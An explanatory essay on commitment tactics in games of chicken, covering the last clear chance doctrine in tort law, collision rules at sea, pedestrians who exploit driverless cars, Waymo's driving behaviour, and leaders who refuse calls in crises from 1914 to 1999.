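Suppose each driver's loss of 10 in a crash is damage to a car, which money can fully compensate, and the first driver's brakes have failed because he neglected them. The second driver sees this in time to avoid a crash but keeps going. Because she had the last clear chance, the court makes her pay for both cars, so she loses 20 and he loses nothing.

In the earlier example, ten drivers in a hundred failed to stop for him, and he lost 0.1 on average by committing himself. Five of the ten had seen him in time but either didn't believe that he couldn't stop or preferred to crash. If the court makes those five pay for his car, he gains 0.4 on average instead. The rule also makes the other 90 more likely to stop, because each of them now does better to yield if she thinks there is more than a one in twenty chance that he can't stop, down from one in ten.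 Always making the last party to act pay therefore gives the party that acts first less reason to be careful.

A judge would probably be less generous to a driver known to have removed his own brakes on purpose, since the last clear chance exception was meant for people who had been careless. But after a crash it may be hard to tell whether he removed the brakes or neglected them, and the other driver has to stop in either case.

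Judges have disagreed about how much extra care people must take because someone else is careless. *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (Cirace, 1992) quotes Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1987 that careless people cannot raise the standard of care for everybody they meet, and a Minnesota court, which held in 1938 that it is not careful to rely on other people's care when doing so is obviously dangerous. On Posner's view, the second driver can assume, as she approaches the bridge, that other cars have brakes. The Minnesota court would expect her to drop that assumption if a car was plainly coming too fast.

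### The railway with the bad brake

A party that cannot stop may also be the defendant. Two men drove a cart onto a level crossing in British Columbia without looking out for trains. The driver of an electric railway car saw them and braked, but the brake was defective, and the car hit the cart and killed one of them, Benjamin Sands. With a good brake, the car would have stopped in time. In court, the railway could point out that its driver had done all he could once he saw the cart, and that Sands could have saved himself by looking.

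The case went to the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Canada. In *British Columbia Electric Railway Company v Loach* (1915), the Privy Council held the railway liable. The railway had lost its last chance to avoid the collision through its own fault, so it could not use the lack of a chance as a defence. The published report lists the case under "Continuing Negligence of Defendant", because the railway's fault in using a car with a bad brake continued until the collision. Any other ruling would have rewarded neglect, since a railway with good brakes would have had to pay if its driver forgot to use them, while one with bad brakes and an alert driver would have owed nothing.

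On the bridge, this decision would help a second driver who was looking at her phone. The first driver would have seen her and stopped if his brakes had worked, so he can't use their failure as a defense. The decision would help her much less if she had seen the problem in time and gone on anyway, because then she could have prevented the crash and he could not.

The decision also does not apply when the tactic works. If she stops, nobody is hurt and she has nothing to sue for except a lost turn on the bridge. Deterring him then requires a fine for driving without brakes, whether or not he hits anybody. If he would otherwise have had to yield, he gains 2 units by disabling his brakes, so the fine must be more than 2. If the police catch only one such driver in ten, it must be more than 20.

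### Sharing the loss

Courts needed the last clear chance rule mainly because contributory negligence made them put the whole loss on one side. Britain's Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act of 1945 removed that need by letting a careless claimant recover damages, which the judge reduces by as much as is "just and equitable" given the claimant's share of the responsibility. Maritime lawyers had already been splitting the blame since an international convention of 1910, usually in simple ratios such as 60:40 or 75:25 when two ships collided.

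A judge who can divide the loss may still consider who had the last chance to prevent the accident, but that no longer decides the case. Courts can even reduce damages for conduct that had no effect on whether the accident happened. In Froom v Butcher (1975), the English Court of Appeal reduced a claimant's damages by 20% because he had not worn a seat belt.

Most American states made the same change under the name comparative negligence. Cirace counts about 40 states by 1982 and 44 by 1990. Today only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar careless claimants from recovering anything. The District of Columbia largely does too, except for pedestrians and cyclists in accidents with motor vehicles. Indiana keeps the bar for medical malpractice and for claims against government bodies. The last clear chance is an exception to the bar, so it matters mainly where the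 bar remains. Some of the states that divide losses also refuse compensation to anyone more than 50% to blame, and a driver who had thrown away his brake pedal would probably exceed that limit.

Putting more of the loss from a crash on the bridge onto the driver without brakes discourages the tactic, but it also makes a crash more likely if he tries it anyway. Suppose a judge would put 75% of the combined loss of 20 on him, so that in a crash he would lose 15 and she would lose 5. Committing himself is then better for him than both yielding only if the chance that she fails to stop is below one in sixteen, instead of one in eleven. But she should now stop only if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that he can't, so a display that was just convincing enough before no longer works.

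### Who should move the donkey

Economists who study accident law ask which rules lead people to take precautions worth more than they cost. The standard model assumes that everyone chooses how careful to be at the same time and knows what the courts will decide. Each person can then expect the others to be careful, and Cirace explains that under these assumptions, barring careless claimants from recovering damages works as well as dividing the loss. He argues that the assumptions hide a problem that arises when people act in turn. The second person can see that the first has been careless, and in his last clear chance model the first to act has a significant advantage.

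Suppose Davies could have moved his donkey off the road for 4 shillings, slowing down would have cost Mann 10, and the donkey was worth 100. The cheapest way to prevent the accident is for Davies to move the donkey. If careless owners recover nothing and Mann cares only about money, Mann won't slow down. Davies can foresee this, so he moves the donkey. If Mann has to pay for the donkey, he slows down. Davies can foresee that too, so he leaves the donkey where it is, and preventing the accident costs 10 shillings instead of 4.

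Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, gives a general condition for avoiding this waste. Liability rules lead both parties to act as they should, provided that they lead the second party to act well if and only if the first party did. Surprisingly, this means the second party must be unwilling to rescue the first from the results of his own carelessness, because otherwise the first party will rely on being rescued. Contributory negligence meets the condition in the donkey example, but the last clear chance does not.

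Shavell adds that the result may not hold in an important extension of the model. The condition also has an obvious drawback if people are sometimes careless without having planned it. If Davies simply forgot his donkey, then under contributory negligence Mann would destroy an animal worth 100 shillings to save himself 10 shillings.

Mann may also be careless. Suppose that one driver in ten fails to slow down whatever the law is, and that Davies knows this.

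| Rule | Davies's average loss if he leaves the donkey | What Davies does | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owners recover nothing | 100 | Moves it | 4 |
| The driver with the last clear chance pays | 0 | Leaves it | 19 |
| The court splits the loss equally | 5 | Moves it | 4 |

The 19 shillings consist of 9 for slowing down nine times in ten and 10 for killing the donkey the tenth time. When the court splits the loss, Davies can expect to lose half the donkey's value one time in ten, which on average is slightly more than it would cost him to move the donkey. If he forgets to move it, an attentive driver will still slow down, because slowing down costs 10 shillings and hitting the donkey would cost 50. This fits Cirace's conclusion that dividing the loss works better once people act in turn or can't be sure of each other. The result depends on the numbers, though. If only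 one driver in twenty failed to slow down, Davies's average loss would be 2.5 shillings and he would leave the donkey in the road.

A better solution, in principle, would be to let Mann bill Davies 10 shillings whenever Mann had to slow down. Davies would then spend the 4 shillings it takes to move the donkey, and Mann would still slow down if he found it there. Contract law comes close to this. A buyer whose supplier fails to deliver is expected to look for a replacement, and can charge the supplier for the extra cost. Lawyers call this the mitigation of damages. *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (Wittman, 1981) treats it and the last clear chance as related doctrines. On the road, though, the cost of braking for somebody is usually too small to be worth claiming, and hard to prove.

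In many settings, people can exploit the care they expect from others. *Common Law Control of Strategic Behavior* (Grady, 1988) discusses the dispute between railways and farmers over sparks from steam engines. A farmer may stack straw beside the line and leave the railway to prevent the fire, or a railway may neglect its engines and leave the farmer to move his straw. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car, expecting it to stop, is in much the same position as Davies.

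### Ships that must hold their course

Under Rule 17 of the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, when one ship has to keep out of a second ship's way, the second must keep its course and speed so that the two don't dodge in the same direction. The second ship may act once it's clear that the first isn't giving way. It must act when the ships are so close that the first can't prevent a collision alone.

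Suppose a tanker has to give way to a ferry and needs 1,000 metres to turn clear, while the ferry needs 300. If the tanker is still coming on at 1,000 metres, the ferry's captain can't insist on his priority. He has entered the second of Schelling's three periods, and the rule requires him to use his remaining chance to avoid a collision. The tanker's captain gets his way for the moment, but under the same rule his ship still has a duty to give way even if the ferry acts. If the ships collide, a court can blame both.

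The regulations even give priority to a ship that can't steer. Other ships under power must keep out of the way of a vessel "not under command", which shows two red lights, one above the other, at night. The driver without brakes needs a signal like this, which is visible from far away and which every sailor understands. But the signal is meant for a ship that "exceptional circumstance" has left unable to manoeuvre. A captain who disabled his own rudder to gain priority would be abusing it, and if captains did this often, others would stop trusting the signal.

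### Insurance and the right of way

Schelling suggested that the right of way might go to the first driver who is visibly insured against everything. This insurance works in the same way as a court award. If an insurer pays for his whole loss in a crash, that driver gets +1 or 0 by going on and 0 or −1 by yielding, so going on is better whatever the other driver does. Partial cover is also enough if it exceeds 9 units, the same figure that the forfeit in the earlier example had to exceed.

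Schelling found a more practical version among trade unions that pool their strike funds, which visibly gives each union less reason to avoid a strike. He also noted that insurance companies are better than private citizens at threatening to sue. A citizen might settle to avoid the trouble, but a company has to consider how its reputation will affect later accident claims, so the other side can expect it to go to court.

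Real insurance seldom makes a driver as fearless as the one in the footnote. It doesn't undo injuries, he may still have to pay part of the damage, and his insurer can refuse to pay for a collision he caused on purpose.

Compensation can also remove the second driver's reason to yield. If a court always made the driver without brakes pay for both cars, and only the cars were at risk, she would lose nothing in a crash and 1 by yielding, so she would drive onto the bridge. The last clear chance doctrine removes this incentive because it applies to claimants as well as defendants. If she saw that he couldn't stop, had time to brake and went on anyway, she can't make him pay for her car.

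## Drivers and pedestrians who do not look

A driver who sees a danger in time to avoid it can lose her claim in court. Seeing a signal can also be a disadvantage, and some people on the road deliberately avoid seeing one.

### The policeman and the truck

Schelling describes a motorist at a busy intersection where a policeman is directing traffic. If the motorist plainly sees the policeman's signal and drives on anyway, he has openly disobeyed, and the policeman has a reason and a duty to give him a ticket. If the motorist avoids looking, he can still take the right of way, and the policeman may think he is only stupid and leave him alone. Sometimes the policeman would also rather not look, because once he notices open disobedience, he has to drop more urgent work and go after the driver to protect the reputation of the force.

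Schelling adds that children are good at missing a parent's warning glance, because a parent who knows the child saw it has to punish disobedience. Adults avoid asking permission when they expect a refusal. He also quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman, who called hinting "deniable communication", since the sender can act as if he had not sent the message and the recipient as if he had not received it.

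The motorist avoids a ticket by looking away, but the other drivers stop because his car is in front of them. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling mentions people who force a concession more directly, by walking against the lights on busy streets and stepping in front of trucks to deter them. A truck would hurt the pedestrian far more than she could hurt its driver, but he will still brake if he believes she will keep walking.

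The pedestrian can usually stop later than the driver can. Suppose a car approaches at 25 miles an hour (40 km/h), with the same brakes as the car on the bridge. It needs 16 metres to stop, so even if the driver reacts instantly, his last chance to brake in time comes 1.4 seconds before he reaches her path. She can halt or step back in perhaps half a second. For the 0.9 seconds in between, only she can prevent the collision, so the driver is in the same position as the truck with the long stopping distance. If she is watching him, he can keep going and expect her to step back.

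A driver can't expect a pedestrian who isn't watching to use her later chance to avoid the crash, because she won't notice that he has kept his speed. He has to treat his own chance as the last one. If he is looking at his phone, neither of them prevents the crash.

### Stares, wallets and white canes

Experiments on whether drivers stop more often for pedestrians who look at them have given conflicting results. Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, in *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, summarise a 2015 field experiment in which Nicolas Guéguen and two colleagues observed 2,560 drivers at four pedestrian crossings. Of the drivers the pedestrian stared at, 67.7% stopped, compared with 55.1% of the others. If each group contained about half the drivers, chance would seldom produce a gap of even four points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe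 Crossings*, the researchers suggested that drivers may have taken the stare as a wordless order to stop, or that the brief contact may have made them feel friendlier toward the pedestrian.

An older experiment found the opposite. Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) measured how cars' speeds changed when trained pedestrians started to cross in front of ordinary drivers, 960 times in all at two sites. Drivers slowed down or stopped more when the pedestrian did not look at the car. They also did so more when they were driving slowly, when the pedestrian stepped out further ahead of them, when there was a marked crossing and when a group was crossing. According to Bourquin and colleagues, the effect of looking was statistically significant at one site and was in the same direction at the other.

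The difference may come from what the pedestrians were doing. Guéguen's pedestrians were waiting at the crossing, and a driver may not have known that a pedestrian wanted to cross until she stared at him. Katz's pedestrians had already started to cross, so the drivers knew they wanted to cross but had to guess whether they would stop. A pedestrian who was looking at the car might have stopped, but one who wasn't looking probably wouldn't have. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it.

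Instructors who teach blind people to get around disagree about whether their students should face the traffic, so Bourquin and colleagues ran their own experiments in Kalamazoo, Michigan. One of the researchers stood at the kerb with a long white cane and turned his head in various ways, without ever crossing. At traffic lights, an observer judged that 60% of turning drivers yielded when he only displayed the cane and 40% when he also gazed steadily at the car. With 20 trials of each kind, the gap was four drivers, and the researchers found no significant difference there or at a roundabout. Samples this small could easily miss an effect as large as Guéguen's.

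An earlier study by three of the same researchers comes closer to testing Schelling's idea. At crossings without signals, drivers yielded significantly more often to a pedestrian who moved into the street prominently using a white cane than to one without a cane. A white cane is a more convincing sign than averted eyes that a pedestrian may not see approaching cars, because few sighted people carry one. Drivers may also have stopped out of consideration for a blind person, regardless of whether they expected him to step back.

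None of these experiments distinguishes a pedestrian who refuses to look from one who isn't paying attention. Katz's pedestrians pretended to be busy with a wallet or a piece of paper before stepping out, so they looked distracted to drivers. Guéguen's pedestrians didn't stare. To test the difference, a pedestrian would have to glance at the car, visibly notice it and then turn away. That might work less well than seeming distracted, because the driver would know she was aware of him and might suspect she was still watching from the corner of her eye.

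### What a pedestrian can see through a windscreen

If pedestrians got most of their information from drivers' eyes, they would lose little by looking away, because they can seldom see them. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of a car taken from 5 to 30 metres away in nine kinds of light. In one experiment, 180 people said whether there was a driver in the car, and in another, 180 people said where the driver was looking. Both groups could answer that they couldn't see. In the second experiment, people gave that answer 87% of the time overall, 91% at 15 metres and 60% at 5 metres. When they said where the driver was looking, they were right only about 60% of the time.

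Before the test, 66% of participants said that they usually tried to make eye contact with drivers when they crossed, and 79% believed that pedestrians could do so through a windscreen. Afterwards, 53% believed it. Movement, which photographs leave out, might help people pick out a driver's head. But a car 30 metres away at 20 miles an hour arrives in 3.3 seconds, and AlAdawy and colleagues point out that pedestrians need a longer gap than that, so they will have decided before the car is that close. The researchers conclude that pedestrians decide mainly by how the car moves and may explain the decision to themselves afterwards as eye contact.

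Eye contact seems to reassure pedestrians. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), participants watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They held it down more when the driver made eye contact. It is harder to say how often drivers and pedestrians make eye contact on real streets. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier studies had assumed eye contact took place without measuring it. They developed a way to detect it and tested it indoors on 30 people acting as pedestrians.

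The driver can see the pedestrian better than she can see him, since she is standing in the open, and he can probably tell which way her head is turned. She is a little like Schelling's parachutist with the one-way radio. She can signal with her face, but she learns about the driver mostly from the speed of his car, and she can't see that either when she turns her head away.

### A car that always stops

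AlAdawy and colleagues describe two experiments in which people reacted differently to a car that seemed to have no driver. In one, on a real street, most pedestrians decided when to cross from the car's movement alone, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed that nobody seemed to be driving. In the other, many participants said they wouldn't cross because they couldn't confirm anybody had seen them.

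In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argued that pedestrians would learn to take advantage of driverless cars. He imagined Manhattan in 2050, gridlocked because people cross wherever they like in front of cars programmed to stop for them. Today, he wrote, pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. With a driverless car they could rule that out, so they could cross with impunity as long as the car had room to brake.

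Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect could be. If a pedestrian would lose 10,000 in a collision instead of 10, she should wait whenever the chance that the car won't stop is above one in 10,000. Suppose one human driver in 2,000 would fail to stop for her, and one driverless car in 100,000. She should wait for the human drivers and step out in front of the driverless cars. She waits for careful human drivers only because she can't tell them from the reckless ones. If she couldn't tell which cars were driverless either, she should step out only once more than about 82% of cars were driverless. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise, so she can step out in front of them long before they reach that share.

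A pedestrian who looks away from a human driver keeps him from frightening her into stepping back. She could look straight at a car that was certain to stop as she walked out, because it couldn't frighten her.

*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, predicts that the habit will spread from pedestrians to cyclists, who will merge without checking, and to delivery drivers, who will double-park in front of robotaxis. Each delay would be short, but together they could bring city traffic to a halt.

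Surveys give the prediction some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper about pedestrians and convoys of automated trucks, lists an Australian survey of 493 people who were significantly more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human-driven one, and thought it less dangerous. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. People may behave differently in front of an approaching car than they say they would in a questionnaire.

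In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. As the law required, a safety operator could stop it in an emergency, and had to do so three times. All the pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. In the model that best fitted the crossings, a crash was only as bad as losing three seconds. The pedestrians surely minded being run over more than that, so the figure probably reflects their confidence that somebody would stop the car. This result supports Millard-Ball's reasoning about people who are certain the car will stop, but it can't show how certain people would be on an ordinary street.

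*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) provides contrary evidence. In the dangerous encounters it examined, pedestrians gave way more often to automated vehicles than to human drivers, perhaps because automated vehicles were unfamiliar to them. However, a computer model generated those encounters, and if unfamiliarity is the reason, pedestrians should become less cautious as robotaxis become common.

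### Robotaxis that stopped being polite

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities. Its cars used to come close to Millard-Ball's assumption, at least with other drivers. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other car go first. In the payoff table, a car with that reputation gets −1 against everybody who knows about it.

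Waymo then changed the software. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, says that it has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. He says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture, and said that Waymos now go round such obstacles. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was clear of its front. The change suggests that always giving way caused too many problems in a busy city, as Millard-Ball's argument would predict. But Ludwick described only disruption to traffic, and didn't blame pedestrians for exploiting the cars.

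Even before those reports, Waymos didn't always stop for people on foot. In December 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed them at a marked crossing near his home. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes his finding that more than a dozen failed to yield to him in a week. He would step onto the crossing, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop.

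Fowler's method matters because a person who looks and waits shows that he can still hold back. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* reports Waymo's statement that its system considers whether people seem about to cross or are only milling around, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk whatever the software predicts. The recordings can't show what the cars would have done if he had kept walking without looking, which would have been dangerous to try.

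If software treats hesitation as a reason to keep going, a pedestrian again has something to gain by looking away. A car can hold its speed until the last moment it could still brake in time, and some pedestrians who see it coming will hesitate before then. A pedestrian who isn't looking won't, but she has to trust that the software will stop for her, and she gives up the chance to save herself if it doesn't.

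Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, would rather have the cars stop conspicuously for anyone standing on a marked crossing, and he hopes human drivers will follow their example. A pedestrian who sees a car stop this way knows she can go, but she also learns to expect the next Waymo to stop. A signal that makes crossings safer can therefore weaken the car's position in later encounters.

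Others have looked for ways to make pedestrians wait without endangering them. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a driverless car and a pedestrian who meet at a crossing without signs and can signal their intentions only by their positions. If the car has no other means of influence, it can discourage her from going first only by leaving some doubt about whether it will stop. Researchers have suggested adding radio messages between vehicles, virtual money to help settle who goes first, and small water pistols mounted on the car. With the standard payoffs, being sprayed would have to lower her payoff by more than 1 to make her wait for a car that was sure to stop, because she gains only 1 by going first.

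### Programmed to take the last chance

If a car's software always brakes when it can, a pedestrian who steps out while the car can still stop has in effect moved first. She may be able to jump back after it is too late for the car to stop, but she won't need to, so the car has the last chance that matters. Its makers have committed it to giving way, and everybody knows this beforehand.

That commitment applies only while the car can still stop. The table gives the stopping distances for the brakes used above, assuming an instant reaction.

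| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time before the crossing when the chance ends |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 7 metres | 0.9 seconds |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 16 metres | 1.4 seconds |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 31 metres | 2.0 seconds |

A pedestrian can safely force a car going 17 miles an hour to stop from less than a quarter of the distance she would need at 35, so the argument for exploitation applies best to slow city streets. When she is too close for the car to stop, only she has a last chance to avoid a collision, however the makers have programmed the car, and she loses that chance if she isn't looking.

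According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), a nine-year-old ran into the street in front of a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo going 17 miles an hour braked hard but could not stop in time. The child was not seriously hurt. In August 2026 a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco. Her father said a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her, and the company replied that the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*).

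A car that never misses its chance to stop will also stop when it doesn't need to. If hitting somebody is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the software should brake for any object that has more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being a person. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites research at the University of California, Irvine, which found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. Pedestrians can also easily fool such a car into stopping by seeming slightly likely to step out. Even so, the same article reports an insurance industry estimate that Waymos had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, so the unnecessary stops have not cancelled the safety benefit.

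A driverless car can't avoid a policeman's gaze as a motorist can, but it has had some of the same immunity. In September 2025 two officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. Bindley writes that the window rolled down and a Waymo employee apologised through a speaker. The police could not issue a ticket because California law didn't yet let them cite a car without a driver, though the law was about to change.

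Regulators can penalise the company instead. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the public transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some illegally passed stopped school buses. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from every freeway in the state after three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone.

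## Leaders who do not answer in a crisis

The officers who stopped a Waymo in San Bruno had no driver to ticket, but they spoke to someone at the company. A government that tries to reach a rival in a crisis sometimes gets no answer.

A message between governments has to pass through several people. A president's call to another country's leader goes through a switchboard, and the leader may then have to get an order to an army. An operator may turn away a call that the leader would have wanted to take, the leader may refuse to listen, or an official may cut the leader off from his own generals.

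### The general's telephone

On 30 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, tried to persuade Tsar Nicholas II to mobilise the whole army. Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and Russia had begun a partial mobilisation. The tsar had approved general mobilisation the evening before and then withdrawn his approval. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, chief of the general staff, told Sazonov that he would break his telephone and stay out of sight if the tsar agreed again, so that nobody could give him another counter-order.

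The Taranaki Daily News's *Tsar and the War* (1927), a summary of Sazonov's own recollections, describes the audience that afternoon. Kaiser Wilhelm II had telegraphed that he could not go on mediating if Russia continued to mobilise against Austria-Hungary, and that the tsar would be responsible for the result. The tsar took offence, saying that Austria had mobilised first and that stopping now would leave Russia disarmed. He hesitated for some time because he did not want to send thousands of men to their deaths, but he gave the order. Sazonov telephoned it to Yanushkevich and told him that he could now smash his telephone. The newspaper summary ends with the tsar's order and does not cover this call.

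The tsar himself was easy to reach. He and the kaiser were cousins and wrote to each other during the last days of the crisis, in an exchange that Žukas (2026) analyses in *Cousins on the Brink*. Breaking the telephone would have cut the tsar off from his army. The kaiser could still have persuaded him, but this would not have helped Germany because the tsar could not have stopped the army.

Yanushkevich wanted to keep the tsar from wavering, and he had no reason to tell the Germans about his plan. They knew only that Russia was mobilising, and they declared war on 1 August. Sazonov had told the tsar that every attempt to prevent the disaster had failed, so he was probably preparing for a war he thought certain, not trying to make Germany back down. The Norwegian directive of 1949, which told officers to treat any order to stop as false, also removed the option to stop, but it could discourage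 an attacker who knew about it. Yanushkevich's plan, known only to him and Sazonov, could not deter anyone. It could only have done harm, because if the kaiser had made an acceptable offer that evening, the tsar would have had no way to act on it.

### Kosygin's call to Mao

In March 1969 China and the Soviet Union, Communist states that had become bitter rivals, fought over Zhenbao, a small island in a river on their border. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards there on 2 March, and the Soviet army attacked on 15 March but could not drive the Chinese off. *Restoring Chaos to History* (Lüthi, 2012) counts 30 Chinese and at least 91 Soviet dead. On the afternoon of 15 March, Soviet radio stations broadcast implied threats of nuclear war in Chinese.

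On 21 March Radio Moscow denied that there had been any nuclear threats, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong on the direct line between Moscow and Beijing. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and hung up. The East German embassy in Beijing reported in the Wilson Center's *Telegram to East German Foreign Ministry from Ambassador to China* (1969) that Kosygin was calling at the Soviet politburo's request and would also have spoken to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai.

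Zhou was shocked by what the operator had done, and said that even countries at war must not cut down the messenger. Three years later he told President Nixon the story and laughed about it, according to Jim Mann's Los Angeles Times column *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). Zhou told Nixon that the operator had acted without orders. He had an obvious motive to tell a foreign president this, but his shock in 1969 is consistent with it.

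Mao was out of reach that day by accident, but the next day his government decided to refuse contact by telephone. Zhou explained the decision in *Zhou Enlai's Report to Mao Zedong and Mao's Comments* (1969). The Soviet embassy kept asking for Mao's telephone number. Meanwhile, Chinese scouts had seen Soviet troops moving near Zhenbao, and Zhou had learned that Soviet commanders were pushing their front-line units to act. He thought that the Soviets might try to take the island that day and that the calls were an empty gesture. He proposed putting more troops and weapons on the river bank and waiting for the Soviets to attack first. He also proposed sending them a note saying that the telephone was no longer a proper means of contact and that they should use diplomatic channels. Mao agreed, and added an order to prepare for negotiations immediately.

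Part of this plan resembles Schelling's tactic, because the troops on the river bank left the Soviets to decide whether there would be a battle. With the telephone line closed, nobody could threaten or reassure Mao at the last minute, but diplomats could still get a message to him in a day or so. That delay would have mattered if an attack had come that afternoon, but it made little difference to negotiations over a border. Whether a party is unreachable depends on how much time is left, just as a driver's ability to stop depends on how far he is from the bridge.

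Neither side attacked again on the frozen rivers that season, but the closed line may have had nothing to do with it. The ice was due to melt, and the previous winter's clashes had also stopped until the following winter.

Soviet threats still reached China by other routes. American intelligence reported that Kosygin's son-in-law, on a visit to Boston, had hinted at an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities to see how Americans would react. Western newspapers speculated about such an attack. In July, four Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked to study the international situation reported that this talk was mostly an empty threat, though they thought a short Soviet war against China was possible. The Chinese leaders therefore heard the threat but protected themselves by not believing it.

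The two governments also kept talking at a lower level. Moscow offered on 29 March to reopen border negotiations that had stalled in 1964. In May, China agreed to convene a joint commission on river navigation, which met from June to August and settled only minor issues. More clashes followed in July and August. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the worst of them, in Xinjiang on 13 August, as a Soviet surprise attack that killed and wounded many Chinese guards. Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September, almost six months after his call. According to the Wilson Center, Kosygin proposed more trade and normal rail and air links, and accepted that China would keep criticising the Soviet Union's politics and ideology.

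After China's silence, Kosygin had to come to Beijing, and he gave ground when he got there, but Lüthi argues that the year's events were less planned than this outcome suggests. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state, had wrecked the institutions China needed to run its foreign policy, and three factions were competing for power. Mao didn't seem to value being out of touch. After the second battle he complained that China was isolated and that nobody wanted to make friends with it. On 1 May he apologised to foreign ambassadors for the violence against their embassies, and by mid-August China had sent ambassadors to almost 20 countries.

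The silence also did nothing to correct a misunderstanding. Mao meant the first ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but Moscow took it as a sign that China had become more aggressive, according to a study by CNA, an American research organisation.

### Calls from Washington

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Clinton wanted to tell the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, that it had been a mistake, and he wanted help with the crowds in Beijing who were throwing rocks at the American embassy and had trapped the ambassador inside. Less than two years earlier, he and Jiang had announced a presidential hotline so that they could confer "at a moment's notice". According to Mann, the Americans suggested a conversation, without success. On the Monday after the bombing, Jiang talked to the Russian president, Boris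 Yeltsin, on the line between Beijing and Moscow.

In 1989, President Bush tried to telephone Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, after the army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. James Lilley, the American ambassador at the time, told Mann that nobody answered. The two countries had no hotline then, so the call might have failed for ordinary reasons, but that explanation is harder to accept for 1999.

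Mann suggested that Chinese leaders might be insecure, or that Americans were conceited to think they could do important business by telephone. He also thought that Jiang had encouraged the demonstrations as a show of strength, something Deng had always avoided. If Mann was right about the demonstrations, the silence helped Jiang, because Clinton couldn't ask him directly to call off the crowds and Jiang didn't have to refuse.

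Clinton was calling to explain himself, not to make a threat, so the parallel with a driver who won't listen to the horn is incomplete. An explanation can help the side that gives it, because it might end the quarrel. By not answering, Jiang could delay saying whether he accepted the explanation while the pressure on the Americans grew. Kidnappers who stop calling a family rely on a similar effect.

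### Telling one silence from another

A leader may leave a call unanswered because of disorder, anger, slowness, fear or calculation, and the caller usually can't tell which. But each cause should lead to different behaviour before and after the silence.

| Why nobody answers | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody acted without orders, or equipment failed | Leaders are surprised and try to repair the damage | Officials repeat the refusal after the leaders know |
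| The leaders have not agreed what to say | They answer soon after a meeting that settles their position | They settled it days before they answered |
| The leader fears that a call would reveal where he is | He avoids telephones altogether, even with friends, and moves around | He chats with another president |
| They want to punish the caller | They cut other contacts too, and ask for nothing | They offer to talk in return for a concession |
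| They want to put pressure on the caller | They make a demand by another route, and answer when they get it | The silence ends although the caller has given nothing |

Internal Chinese government papers written at the time allow a fairly confident answer for 1969. The first refusal came from an operator who exceeded his authority. The second came from leaders who suspected a trick, which doesn't quite match any of the explanations in the table. Zhou thought that Kosygin's friendliness was false and that talking might distract China from a Soviet attack. He didn't think that hearing a Soviet threat would weaken him.

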